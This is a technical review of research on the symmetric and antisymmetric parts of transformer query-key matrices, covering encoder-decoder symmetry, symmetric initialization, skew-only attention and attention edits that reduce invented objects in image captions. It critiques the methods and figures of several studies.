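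The other awkward case is ModernBERT, an encoder trained to fill in hidden tokens. Its median symmetry score is 0.18, close to GPT-2's and almost the same as Llama 2 13B's. By the paper's reasoning, it should be at least as symmetric as BERT, because its training hides 30% of tokens, twice BERT's rate. Rotary encoding may be the cause, since a model that uses it applies W unchanged only at distance zero. Among rotary models with separate keys, the encoder's lead shrinks to a few hundredths, although this comparison includes only one encoder.

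ModernBERT's symmetry scores also vary a lot between layers, with an upper quartile of about 0.36. Every third layer attends to the whole text and uses slower rotations than the others. If these layers are the more symmetric ones, that would support the explanation based on rotary encoding.

### Adding up the heads in a layer

Each layer's symmetry score is computed from W, the sum of its heads' query-key matrices. The model never uses this sum, because each head applies its own softmax to its own attention scores. The symmetry score of the sum can also be very different from those of the individual heads.

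Suppose one head links adjectives to nouns, with matrix u v^T, and another links nouns to adjectives, with matrix v u^T. Each head has s = 0, but their sum is symmetric, so the layer has s = 1 even though each head links words in only one direction.

The same thing happens if one head attends to the previous token and another to the next. With orthonormal position vectors, each has s = 0, but the second matrix is the transpose of the first, so their sum is again symmetric. An encoder can have both kinds of head, but a decoder's causal mask rules out the second. Some of the gap between BERT and GPT-2 could therefore come from pairs of heads that attend in opposite directions, even if no individual head in BERT is more symmetric. Symmetry scores for single heads would show how much this matters. Comparisons that split the attention scores on real texts also disagree about BERT and GPT-2, as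 the next section describes.

### Training the same model both ways

The paper's own training runs avoid several of these problems. Saponati and colleagues trained a 12-layer BERT model as an encoder, to fill in hidden tokens, and as a decoder, to predict the next token. Both versions had separate keys and added positions to their token vectors. The researchers repeated the comparison on Wikipedia, Red Pajama (a large collection of web text) and Jigsaw (a set of 159,000 online comments).

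Symmetry scores started near zero. On all three datasets, the encoders became more symmetric than the decoders. The encoders' later layers ended up more symmetric than their early layers and settled sooner.

In the decoders, most layers stayed close to an even split between symmetric and antisymmetric parts, but the middle layers became strongly antisymmetric, with negative scores. Separate one-way links can't produce a negative score, so these layers must contain either links with opposite signs in the two directions or key preferences stored in antisymmetric form. The paper includes no analysis of which tokens the layers connect, so it's unclear which of the two occurred.

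These runs are the best evidence that the difference between encoders and decoders results from training. They don't isolate the cause, though, because the encoder, unlike the decoder, can attend in both directions and also predicts hidden tokens instead of the next one.

Models with both an encoder and a decoder help separate the effect of two-way attention from the effect of training to fill in hidden tokens. In T5, the encoder reads a damaged text in both directions, and the decoder then generates the missing pieces from left to right. The encoder doesn't predict any tokens, so the theorem's pairing of tokens that predict each other doesn't apply to it. Yet the paper finds that the encoder halves of encoder-decoder models are also more symmetric than the decoder halves. This suggests that two-way attention matters more for symmetry than the fill-in task does.

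The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's. Among models that add positions to token vectors and don't share keys, the layer matrices of encoders are clearly more symmetric than those of decoders, and the gap appears during training. The evidence is thin for models with rotary positions, and the scores are too uncertain to use for models with shared keys.

### Starting from a symmetric matrix

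If encoders become symmetric during training anyway, starting them symmetric might save time. Saponati and colleagues tested this by choosing W_Q at random, setting W_K equal to it, and then letting the two matrices change separately. The table compares each encoder's final loss after this symmetric start and after an ordinary random start. The last column gives the share of training that remained when the symmetrically initialized model reached the ordinary model's final loss, so 73% means it needed only 27% of the training.

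| Encoder | Data | Loss, random start | Loss, symmetric start | Training saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 layers | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers | Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers | Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 layers | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers | Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

On a project page, Saponati and colleagues add results for a 24-layer encoder trained on Red Pajama. The encoder's loss fell from 0.209 to 0.189, and the reported saving is 34% in the page's table but 44% in its text.

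The symmetric start helped in six of the seven settings, and the exception was a 12-layer model on the smallest dataset. The savings were much larger with 4 layers than with 12. Each setting has only one pair of losses and no estimate of variation between runs, so the smaller differences could be noise. The losses are also for the training task, so they don't measure accuracy on the tasks people use encoders for.

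It's unclear whether symmetry caused the improvement. Setting W_K equal to W_Q also rules out negative eigenvalues, so every token starts with a positive score for itself. With BERT-base's usual initialization, this tying makes a token initially attend to itself about 12 times as much as to a token with an orthogonal vector. When W_Q and W_K are initialized independently, attention starts out nearly uniform.

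The benefit could therefore come from starting with heads that attend to similar tokens. Saponati and colleagues mention that earlier work had improved image classifiers by starting W near the identity matrix, which has the same effect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the savings were larger in the 4-layer model, where the corresponding factor is only about 2.3. A useful control would flip the sign of half of W_K's columns, which would keep W symmetric but give it as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

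The same experiment also indirectly tests the theorem's assumption. If W_Q = W_K and G is symmetric, both matrices receive the same update and remain equal, so W stays symmetric. In the experiment, W lost some of its symmetry during training, although it ended up more symmetric than after a random start. So G can't have been exactly symmetric, and β_ij and β_ji must have differed. It is harder to tell how much they differed, because small differences can build up over 200,000 steps.

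### Forbidding the skew part

A stricter experiment keeps W_Q and W_K equal throughout training, so N is always zero. *Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training* (2024) proposed this for BERT. The paper argues that queries and keys probably rely on some of the same features, because both come from the same token vectors, and that an ordinary head has to learn those features twice. Using one matrix for both removes a third of the weights that produce queries, keys and values.

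The paper also proposed a "pairwise" version that puts a small learned matrix M between the two copies of W_Q, so that W = W_Q M W_Q^T. Unless M is symmetric, W has a skew part again. Queries and keys still have to use the same directions in token space, so W_Q must capture both features to link adjectives to nouns. The score of 79.36 in the published abstract, on a standard set of language-understanding tests called GLUE, is for the pairwise version, so it doesn't show that BERT does well without N.

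In *NoiseFormer*, Nyshadham and Polisetty (2026) applied the plain version to GPT-style decoders. They report that it performs worse than ordinary attention, as it had for BERT, and attribute this to its inability to represent asymmetric relationships between tokens.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment removes negative eigenvalues in S as well as asymmetry, and GPT-2's L1H5 needs those eigenvalues to avoid copies of the current token. Some of the lost accuracy may come from losing heads like this. Requiring M to be symmetric in the pairwise version would remove N but still allow negative eigenvalues, so it would be a fairer test of what the skew part contributes.

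Nyshadham and Polisetty's remedy raises further doubts about their explanation. They add Gaussian noise to the symmetric scores before the softmax, and the model learns the noise's mean and variance for each layer or head. They report that this recovers the lost performance on GLUE and in generated text. But the mean adds the same amount to every score in a row, so the softmax cancels it and only the random variation can affect attention. The noise makes the score from i to j differ from the score from j to i, but the difference is random and doesn't depend on which token is the adjective and which is the noun. If such noise restores performance, missing information about direction probably wasn't the main reason for the loss.

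## Routing and filtering in 1,776 heads

The symmetry scores in the previous section come from weights alone. Jamil and Kapadia instead split the scores that heads compute on actual sentences. They studied the 1,776 heads in GPT-2 small, medium and large, BERT-base and Pythia-410M. They conclude that trained models rely mainly on filtering, their name for the symmetric part, and that routing, the antisymmetric part, needs far fewer dimensions than the weights provide for it.

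### The measurements

Jamil and Kapadia ran six texts through each model. The texts ranged from "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", at 10 tokens, to a 49-token passage about fluid dynamics. For every head, they split each text's table of scores, computed the skew-to-symmetric ratio ρ, and averaged ρ over the six texts.

The median ρ was below 0.7 for the GPT-2 models, about 0.7 for BERT-base, and 0.39 for Pythia-410M. At a ρ of 0.7, the skew part makes up 33% of the table's squared size, and at 0.39, it makes up 13%.

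The tables for GPT-2 and Pythia include the scores for later tokens, which the causal mask discards. Jamil and Kapadia had good reason to include them, because a masked table contains minus infinities, which would swamp both parts. But as a result, 45% to 49% of each table consists of scores that the model never uses.

### What random weights would give

An untrained head can have a ρ well below 1 on real text, so a ρ below 1 after training is not enough to show that training favours filtering.

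As a baseline, O'Desky calculates that ρ² would be about (n - 1)/(n + 1) if the scores in a table of n tokens were independent random numbers. This gives a ρ of 0.90 for the shortest of the six texts and 0.98 for the longest.

Scores on real text are not independent, even when the weights are random, because token vectors resemble each other. Suppose each token vector is a shared vector m plus a part of its own. Then every score includes the same term, m^T W m. A table filled with one number is symmetric, so this term adds only to the symmetric part.

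The table below gives the approximate median ρ for heads with random weights on a 30-token text in which every pair of token vectors has the same cosine similarity.

| Similarity between token vectors | Median ρ with random weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |

Similarities this high are realistic, since most pairs of token vectors in the study of GPT-2's L1H5 had similarities between 0.6 and 0.9. Random weights could therefore produce about the same medians as GPT-2 and BERT, so these medians aren't evidence that training made the heads favour filtering. For random weights to produce Pythia's 0.39, similarities would have to be above 0.9, which is possible but would need checking.

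### Centring the scores first

The shared number also has no effect on attention, because adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax. For example, the three-token table with rows (0, 1, -1), (-1, 0, 1) and (1, -1, 0) is purely skew. Adding 2 to every score leaves the attention pattern unchanged but creates a symmetric part with a squared size of 36, against 6 for the skew part, so ρ drops from infinity to 0.41.

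Real models contain terms like this. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) reports the effect of replacing the key biases in pretrained language models with 0, 1, 10 or random values between -5 and 5. On 100 sentences, the models' final outputs stayed the same apart from rounding errors, whereas changing the query or value biases altered them greatly. Setting every key bias to 10 can therefore change the raw scores enormously, and ρ with them, without changing the model's behavior.

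The obvious remedy is to centre the scores before splitting them. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, subtracts each row's average from its scores because a query can raise or lower all its scores at once. The centred scores still determine the attention pattern, and adding a constant to a row of the original scores doesn't change them.

Centring the rows leaves key preferences in the table, and the split divides each one equally between the two parts. These preferences can be very large. In one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, Lee found that the first token scored 6.1 above the row average, while a token's score for itself was only 1.5 above it. Such a column pulls ρ towards 1 but does not reflect how pairs of tokens interact.

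It would therefore be better to subtract the column averages too and report them separately as key preferences. What remains is

T_ij - (average of row i) - (average of column j) + (average of the whole table)

where T_ij is the original score. Adding a constant to any row of T leaves this table unchanged, so its split has a definite answer. It also removes the shared vector m from the comparison. With random weights, and with the tokens' own parts at right angles, ρ returns to about 0.97 for 30 tokens, however similar the full token vectors are. A centred ρ of 0.7 would then be real evidence of training.

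This works for BERT. In GPT-2, full-row averages include discarded scores. Lee distinguishes these from averages over the visible tokens, which are the ones relevant to the model. Visible averages centre each row correctly, but the split still compares every visible score with a discarded one.

### Effective rank

The rank of a matrix counts its nonzero singular values, however small they are. Effective rank is a softer count that gives little weight to the small ones. Researchers define it in several ways. O'Desky uses the participation ratio,

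(sum of σ_k²)² / (sum of σ_k⁴)

where σ_k are the singular values. Four equal singular values give 4, while values of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.04.

In the 9,512 decoder heads that O'Desky examined, the query-key matrix had a median participation ratio of 48.5, and fewer than 1% of heads fell below 2. Jamil and Kapadia found that routing has a much lower effective rank on text than the weights allow, and they interpret the gap as spare capacity.

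A gap can have more ordinary causes. A table for 10 tokens can't have a rank above 10, while the skew part of a GPT-2 head's weights can have a rank of 128. Longer texts relax this limit, but token vectors still lie mostly along a few directions. The whole table is low-rank, not only its skew part. For texts of 256 tokens, Lee found that the 20 largest singular values of the row-centred scores accounted for 98% of the scores' total squared size.

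Key preferences lower the effective rank of routing in a specific way. If b_j is a preference for token j and a_i is a query-only term, their combined contribution to the skew part is

(b_j - a_j)/2 - (b_i - a_i)/2

This has the form w_j - w_i, a ranking of the tokens, and its rank is 2 no matter how many tokens there are. A nonzero skew matrix can't have a lower rank because its singular values come in equal pairs, one for each plane in Constantine and Gower's account. A head that mostly attends to the first token will therefore have low-rank routing, even though it isn't routing anything between pairs of tokens.

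### Removing each part from GPT-2 Large

To find out which part matters more, Jamil and Kapadia changed one part of the attention scores in GPT-2 Large as the model ran, without retraining it. They then measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 14 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

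The intact model had a perplexity of 14.11. The rows of the table show the effect of keeping only the largest singular values of one part while leaving the other part whole.

| Rank kept | Skew part reduced | Symmetric part reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (part removed) | 985 | 12,034 |
| 4 | about 22 | about 500 |
| 8 | 18 | 88 |
| 32 | 14.6 | 15.2 |

Removing either part ruins the model, so it needs both. Jamil and Kapadia emphasise that removing the symmetric part is 12 times worse, which they take as confirmation that the larger part also contributes more to the model's performance.

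However, removing the larger part would probably do more damage even if both parts were equally useful per unit of size. If GPT-2 Large has a ρ just under 0.7, the symmetric part accounts for about two thirds of the squared size of the scores. The experiment has no control that removes equally large pieces from each part, or a random piece of the same size.

The causal mask could also explain this result. Removing the skew part replaces each visible score with the average of that score and the one the mask discards for the same pair of tokens. Removing the symmetric part replaces it with half the difference between them. When the two scores are similar, as they are in a table with a low ρ, averaging preserves most of the visible score and subtracting cancels most of it. That alone would make removing the symmetric part more harmful. Both removals also bring discarded scores into the half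 of the table that the model uses, and training never corrected those scores on that text.

Query-only terms cause a related problem. In an intact head, the softmax cancels a_i, and token j's advantage as a key is b_j. Removing the skew part changes that advantage to (b_j + a_j)/2, and removing the symmetric part changes it to (b_j - a_j)/2. In both cases, the query-only term, which had no effect in the intact head, now changes how much attention each token receives, and the contribution of b_j is halved. In the LLaMA head described above, halving the first token's advantage of 6.1 would reduce its share of attention relative to an average token by a factor of about 21.

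This might explain why restoring just four ranks of the skew part, or two planes, brings perplexity down from 985 to about 22. Measured by log perplexity, the loss that training minimises, those two planes undo 90% of the damage. Restoring four ranks of the symmetric part undoes only 47%. If key preferences and query-only terms dominate the skew part, they fit into a single plane, and restoring that plane would repair the preferences and cancel the spurious terms again. Nobody has tested this. One could centre each row before splitting, repeat the removals, and see whether perplexity still reaches 985.

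Doubling whichever part remains, as suggested earlier for masked models, would also show how much of the damage comes from weakened one-way links.

### Attention with only a skew part

Jamil and Kapadia think that ordinary attention hides its routing because one matrix has to do both jobs. They therefore designed S-D attention, in which the table of scores is a skew matrix minus a diagonal one. (The S in the name stands for their skew matrix, so it is N in the notation used here.) The table is

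L = N - D

where every diagonal entry of D is positive. Each entry depends on the token's own vector and includes a small fixed offset ε. The only "filtering" left is a penalty on a token's attention to itself.

This design guarantees that no eigenvalue of L has a positive real part. Suppose L v = λ v for a vector v of length one, possibly with complex entries, and let v* be its conjugate transpose. Then

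λ = v* L v = v* N v - v* D v

Because N is real and skew, the complex conjugate of v* N v is -v* N v, so v* N v has no real part. The other term, v* D v, is real and positive, so the real part of λ is -v* D v, which is at most -ε.

The researchers trained S-D models in six sizes from 7 million to 355 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At 125 million parameters, the S-D model without layer normalisation reached a perplexity of 37.39, 34% higher than the standard model's 27.87. The two models differ in both attention scores and normalisation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from giving up the symmetric part.

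An S-D head should lose some capability because it can't match similar tokens along shared features. But under a causal mask, any set of visible scores between different tokens has a skew completion, as an earlier section showed, and one-way links such as those in induction heads can still be expressed in skew form.

In the S-D model, removing the skew part gave a perplexity of 699, and removing the diagonal gave 81.0. Jamil and Kapadia call this the reverse of the result in GPT-2 Large, where the symmetric part mattered more. They also report that reducing filtering to rank 4 raises perplexity by 0.9% in the S-D model and by 3,445% in GPT-2 Large. But "filtering" refers to a diagonal in the S-D model, whereas in GPT-2 Large it covers every symmetric interaction between tokens. The S-D model relies on its skew part because it has no other way to connect two different tokens.

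### Rank rises with depth

In S-D models, the skew part has an effective rank of about 2 in the first layer, the lowest possible, and higher ranks in later layers. Jamil and Kapadia call this pattern a spectral cascade. The effective rank was 5 or less in 33% of layers in the 6-layer model and 92% of layers in the 24-layer model.

This pattern develops during training. In the 355-million-parameter model, the first layer's effective rank fell from about 100 after 1,000 steps to 4.58 after 4,000. By step 4,000, the last layer had settled at about 20, and 50% of the layers were low-rank. That share rose to 92% by step 23,000.

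An antisymmetric part of rank 2 can serve several functions. It contributes p_i q_j - q_i p_j to the score from token i to token j, where p and q are two numbers attached to each token. If p is the same for all tokens, this contribution favors tokens with a high (or low) q, regardless of the query. If p varies, it can make different tokens attend to different things. Plotting p and q for a few texts would distinguish these cases, and we would learn much more about early layers from the plots than from the rank.

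Jamil and Kapadia tried using the cascade to make ordinary models smaller. They trained 12-layer models with standard attention but narrower heads in early layers, increasing the key size from 8 entries in the first layer to 64 in the last. This cut attention parameters by 65% and raised perplexity by 8.4%. Adding three layers reduced the perplexity increase to 3.9% but made the model about as large as the standard one.

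They also replaced the softmax in early layers with linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Perplexity rose by 1.4% when they replaced the first four layers, 7.0% for the first seven and 11.8% for the first ten. These numbers only loosely fit Jamil and Kapadia's claim that the increase follows the rank of the layers. Layers five to seven add about 1.9 percentage points each, while layers eight to ten, which have higher ranks, add 1.6 each.

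Neither experiment includes the most important control, a model with the same reductions in different layers. Without it, we can't tell whether the cascade made its reductions in good places or whether any similar reduction would have worked as well.

### Why "unstable" heads are nothing to worry about

Jamil and Kapadia also classify all the pretrained heads as unstable, because their score tables have eigenvalues with positive real parts. S-D attention is meant to fix this instability.

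The term "unstable" comes from systems that change over time according to dy/dt = A y. *Eigenvalue statistics of the real Ginibre ensemble* (Forrester and Nagao, 2007) explains that such a system is stable if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. Otherwise some disturbances grow. The paper also shows that the eigenvalues of a large random matrix spread over a disk centred on zero, so about half of them have positive real parts. A two-by-two random matrix has a one in four chance of being stable, and the chance falls quickly as the matrix grows. Every head is unstable, as one would expect if the scores were random.

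More importantly, a head uses its score table once rather than applying it repeatedly to the same vectors, and the next layer has new scores. With a causal mask, the attention pattern is a triangular matrix, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are each token's attention weight on itself. These lie between 0 and 1 whatever the eigenvalues of the score table are.

A head can go from unstable to stable without any change in its attention pattern, so stability isn't a property of what the head does. The two-by-two example from the start had scores with rows (2, 2) and (0, 1), whose eigenvalues are 2 and 1. Subtracting 6 from both scores in the second row leaves the attention pattern the same, but the row becomes (-6, -5) and the eigenvalues become -1 and -2, which makes the head stable. A result from control theory called pole placement implies that subtracting the right amount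 from each row can make almost any table stable.

The guarantee didn't prevent failures in training either. With the offset ε = 0, all three S-D runs broke down, at steps 3,350, 8,450 and 18,000, although D was still positive and the proof still applied. With ε = 0.01, one of the three runs succeeded, and with ε = 0.05 all three did. Jamil and Kapadia suggest that eigenvalues become overly sensitive to small changes as they approach the imaginary axis. But a purely skew matrix has all its eigenvalues on that axis, and a small change to the matrix moves them by no more than the size of the change. The offset helps, but it isn't known why.

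### Model width or head width

Jamil and Kapadia use the matrix W_Q W_K^T to compare scores on text with the capacity of the weights. This is the usual query-key matrix of model width (768 by 768 in BERT-base) when W_Q has one row for each entry of a token vector, as it does here. If the software stores W_Q transposed, the same formula produces a matrix of head width, which is 64 by 64 in BERT-base.

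The mistake would be easy to make because GPT-2 and BERT store their weights in opposite orientations in the widely used Hugging Face library. Notation also differs between papers. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) writes the model-width matrix as W_Q^T W_K, which would be the head-width matrix in the notation used here.

Splitting a head-width matrix gives a meaningless answer, because the result can change while the head computes exactly the same thing. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W_Q with W_Q G and W_K with W_K (G^-1)^T leaves every attention score and the model-width matrix the same, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) also proves. But this change turns the head-width matrix M = W_Q^T W_K into G^T M (G^T)^-1. For example, if M is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, its symmetry score is 1. If G^T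 has rows (1, -2) and (0, 1), the new matrix has rows (2, 2) and (0, 1), and its symmetry score is 0.56.

The same ambiguity affects other measurements made inside a head. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a method that saves memory by discarding keys based on their cosine similarity to each other can discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. Rotary encoding limits the choice of G but still leaves more than one option.

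The text-level ρ avoids this problem because the scores don't depend on G. Anyone repeating the weight-level comparison should check the shape of the matrix first.

### Why BERT and GPT-2 look alike on text

Saponati and colleagues reported symmetry scores of 0.51 for the weights of BERT-base and 0.15 for those of GPT-2, which correspond to ρ values of 0.57 and 0.86. (If the reported scores are twice too large, the ρ values are 0.77 and 0.93.) On text, Jamil and Kapadia found ρ values of about 0.7 for BERT and slightly less for GPT-2, so the difference between the models disappears or even reverses.

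Both results can be correct. In GPT-2, they probably differ mainly because token vectors share a component. If W's other contributions to the table split as the weights do, with a ρ of 0.86, a constant that makes up 23% of the table's squared size is enough to lower the table's ρ to 0.7. Even a very small term in W can produce a large constant, because every token vector points partly in the same direction.

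BERT moves the opposite way, from 0.57 to 0.7. The most likely reason is that Saponati and colleagues summed the heads in each layer before splitting, which cancels the skew parts of heads that attend in opposite directions. Strong key preferences would also raise ρ on text, since they divide equally between the two parts, but they would have to make up about a third of the table's squared size to explain the whole change.

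Single-head measurements exist for decoders but not for BERT. O'Desky found that between 76% and 99% of heads, depending on the model, had a larger symmetric share than random weights would give. So most decoder heads lean towards symmetry in their weights, and they differ from encoders in degree rather than in kind.

One could settle the question by computing ρ for each head's W, raw scores and centred scores, using the same models and texts as Jamil and Kapadia. If BERT's individual heads are no more symmetric than GPT-2's, the difference in weights came from adding heads together. If they are more symmetric, and the difference reappears in the centred scores, the shared component was masking it in the raw scores.

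## Editing each part to reduce invented objects in image captions

When Jamil and Kapadia removed a whole part from GPT-2 Large, the damage was too general to show much about what the part was for. Tiwari and colleagues made a much smaller change and looked for its effect on one fault. They studied vision-language models, which turn an image into tokens and then generate text about it. When these models describe a photo, they sometimes mention objects that aren't in it, such as a fork beside a plate of food. The researchers conclude that this fault lies mainly in the symmetric part of the query-key matrix.

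Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced the study's main measure, CHAIR, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object that annotators labelled in COCO, a large photo collection. The sentence-level rate, CHAIR_s, is the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object. The instance-level rate, CHAIR_i, is the percentage of object mentions that refer to absent objects.

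### Removing the strongest modes

The method starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes W as a sum of one-way links:

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...

Each term is called a mode. The vectors u_1, u_2, ... have length one and are at right angles to each other, as are v_1, v_2, ..., and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. Tiwari and colleagues suspected that the strongest modes carry habits learned from text, such as expecting a fork wherever there is a plate, which can override the image. For each query head in the middle third of the layers, they did the following:

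1. Form W from the head's query weights and the key weights it uses.
2. Multiply the k largest singular values by 1 - α. The default is k = 3 and α = 1, which removes three modes.
3. Find new query weights that give the edited matrix when multiplied by the old key weights.

The key weights stay fixed because several query heads share them. The whole edit takes 6 to 10 seconds, needs no training data and doesn't slow the model down.

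With α = 1, the new query weights are

W_Q' = (I - u_1 u_1^T - u_2 u_2^T - u_3 u_3^T) W_Q

so the head simply ignores three directions in the vector of whichever token supplies the query.

The researchers chose the middle layers because the top three modes hold the smallest share of ‖W‖² there. In early layers, that share reaches 36% in one model and 71% in another. Editing Qwen's early layers broke its captions, which no longer mentioned any COCO objects. Editing its late layers changed CHAIR_s by only 0.09 points.

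To compare the two parts, the researchers also removed either the strongest eigenvectors of S or the strongest singular modes of N, leaving the other part unchanged. Because N is skew, its singular values come in equal pairs, so the researchers removed twice as many modes from N as from S. They then calculated new query weights as before.

### Results on three models

The table gives CHAIR_s for 4,946 COCO photos, where lower is better. The edits to Qwen and Pixtral removed three modes (six from N), and the edits to InternVL3 removed one (two from N).

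| Edit | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.44 | 33.81 | 34.14 |
| Strongest modes of W | 28.56 | 33.23 | 33.81 |
| Symmetric part only | 29.53 | 33.43 | 34.10 |
| Skew part only | 31.60 | 33.98 | 35.09 |
| Random modes of W | 31.33 | 33.97 | 34.00 |

The full edit cut the rate by 9.2% on Qwen, 1.7% on InternVL3 and 1.0% on Pixtral, so the paper's headline average of 4.0% comes mostly from Qwen. Methods that intervene during generation have larger reported cuts in CHAIR_s, averaging 17% in *Residual Decoding* (2026) and 23% in *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026), although those papers tested partly different models. Qwen did not improve by mentioning fewer objects, since its captions in a run on 2,000 photos averaged 2.67 objects after the edit and 2.54 before.

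Tiwari and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for some of the changes in CHAIR_s:

| Model and edit | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, symmetric only (1,000 photos) | -2.17 | -2.95 to -1.33 |
| Qwen, skew only (1,000 photos) | -0.12 | -0.92 to +0.62 |
| Pixtral, strongest modes of W | -0.36 | -0.85 to +0.17 |
| Pixtral, symmetric only | -0.06 | -0.41 to +0.32 |
| Pixtral, skew only | -0.10 | -0.50 to +0.32 |
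| Pixtral, random modes | -0.17 | -0.56 to +0.21 |

The only clear reduction in this table is from the symmetric edit on Qwen. Every interval for Pixtral includes zero. The changes for InternVL3 are about as small as Pixtral's, but they have no intervals, and neither does the full edit on Qwen.

Pixtral's skew edit has two incompatible results. The main table shows a score of 35.09, an increase of 0.95 points, while the interval estimates show a decrease of 0.10 with an upper limit of +0.32 for the same number of photos. One of these results must be wrong, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from the 35.09, even though it looks like the strongest sign that editing N does harm.

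The CHAIR_i figures are stranger, because the paper reports that 65% of unedited Qwen's object mentions are invented (CHAIR_i) but only 31% of its captions contain an invention (CHAIR_s). At 2.54 objects per caption, each faulty caption would need more than five invented objects on average, whereas the paper's examples mostly show one among several real objects. CHAIR_s is always higher than CHAIR_i in the tables of Rohrbach and colleagues. Swapping the two columns would make the arithmetic work, but *Residual Decoding* lists a CHAIR_s of 30.9% and a CHAIR_i of 8.3% for the same model under another method, which is consistent with the CHAIR_s column as printed. Comparisons between edits are still informative if all of them were scored the same way, but the absolute rates are doubtful.

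### Does the fault lie in the symmetric part?

On Qwen, the symmetric edit achieves about two thirds of the full edit's reduction and the skew edit achieves almost none. The sweep over the number of modes doesn't support Tiwari and colleagues' inference that the skew part carries no hallucination signal. On 1,000 photos, removing two skew modes lowered CHAIR_s by 1.41 points and removing twelve lowered it by 1.67. The main table reports the six-mode edit, which lowered it by only 0.12, the least of the three settings they tried. They give no intervals for the two-mode and twelve-mode edits, but the intervals for comparable edits extend about 0.8 points either way, so both reductions are probably real.

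They also searched 122 combinations of k and α on 500 photos. The lowest CHAIR_s was 24.78 for the full edit, 27.28 for the symmetric edit and 28.16 for the skew edit, all at α = 2, which reverses modes instead of removing them. Picking the lowest of many noisy results exaggerates the improvement, and the listed baseline, 31.44, is the same as for the full set of photos, so it may not have been measured on those 500. Still, the skew edit came within a point of the symmetric one.

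The skew edit also lowered Qwen's F1 score on POPE, a test that asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. The score fell from 86.18 to 82.87, compared with 85.33 after the random edit and 86.50 after the symmetric one. The paper treats this drop as a loss of general ability, but POPE is itself a test of hallucination. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses, so the score alone doesn't show whether the edited model accepts more absent objects or overlooks more real ones. On InternVL3 and Pixtral, the skew and random edits each changed the POPE score by less than a point.

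The random control is also weaker than it looks. Three modes picked at random from 128 hold 2.3% of ‖W‖² on average, while the top three hold at least that much and usually more. The control shows that removing a small piece does little. To show that the strongest modes are responsible for the invented objects, it would have to remove a random piece as large as the top three modes combined.

Attention measurements give better evidence of a real difference. The researchers fed the same 200 images and captions to the edited and unedited versions of Qwen and measured the share of attention that went to image tokens. In the ten layers after the edited ones, that share rose by about 0.4 percentage points per layer with both the full edit and the symmetric edit. The six-mode skew edit produced no such rise.

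They suggest that this small tilt adds up over the roughly 200 tokens of a caption. That is possible, but it fits poorly with another of their measurements. With the preceding text held fixed, the full edit lowered the log-probability of real objects by 0.049 and that of invented ones by only 0.004. Comparing short captions with long ones would test the idea more directly.

The paper's explanation is that S holds "mutual" associations between images and text. But in a captioning model, the image comes before the caption and the causal mask hides later tokens, so caption words can attend to the image but the image can't attend to them. Two-way attention between the image and the caption therefore can't be what causes the invented objects.

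### Why a one-part edit doesn't fit in the query weights

Comparing the two parts this way has a more basic problem. The query weights can't represent an edit to S or N alone, so the researchers tested something else.

If the key weights W_K are fixed, the head's query-key matrix must have the form W_Q' W_K^T, where W_Q' is the new query weights. A token vector orthogonal to every column of W_K has a key of zero, so its score as a key is zero whatever the query weights are. New query weights can therefore change scores only through the part of the key token's vector that lies in the key space, the span of W_K's columns.

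Removing an eigenvector p of S, with eigenvalue λ, means subtracting λ p p^T. This fits only if p lies in the key space, and it never does. Multiplying out S p = λ p gives

2λ p = W_Q (W_K^T p) + W_K (W_Q^T p)

If p were in the key space, the first term on the right would have to be in it too. O'Desky's theorem assumes that the columns of W_Q and W_K are all linearly independent. Under that assumption, the term can only be in the key space if W_K^T p = 0, which makes p perpendicular to the key space. Since p would also be in that space, it would have to be zero. A similar argument rules out removing a pair of modes from N. The assumption held in all 9,512 heads that O'Desky examined.

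Letting the key weights change wouldn't help, because p also lies outside the space of the query weights. Subtracting λ p p^T therefore raises the rank of W from 128 to 129 in these models, and a head with 128 entries per key can't produce a matrix of that rank.

The adjective-noun head shows how much this can matter. Its matrix is W = u v^T, where u and v are perpendicular, and its key space contains only multiples of v. The table compares the intended result of editing one part with the closest result possible with new query weights.

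| Matrix | Adjective's score for noun | Noun's score for adjective |
|---|---|---|
| Original W | 1 | 0 |
| S removed, as intended | 1/2 | -1/2 |
| N removed, as intended | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| S removed, in the query weights | 1/2 | 0 |
| N removed, in the query weights | 1/2 | 0 |

Removing S or removing N produces the same head, with a link half as strong. The two edits were meant to differ in the noun's score for the adjective, but fixed keys can't represent that difference.

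In general, the closest possible edit replaces λ p p^T with λ p (P p)^T, where P p is the projection of p onto the key space. If this projection has squared length c², the actual edit has c² times the intended squared size and a symmetry score of c². For example, if c² = 1/2, half of the intended squared size is lost and a quarter of what remains is skew. For edits to N, the symmetry score of the actual edit can be anywhere from -1 to 0, so up to half of its squared size may be symmetric.

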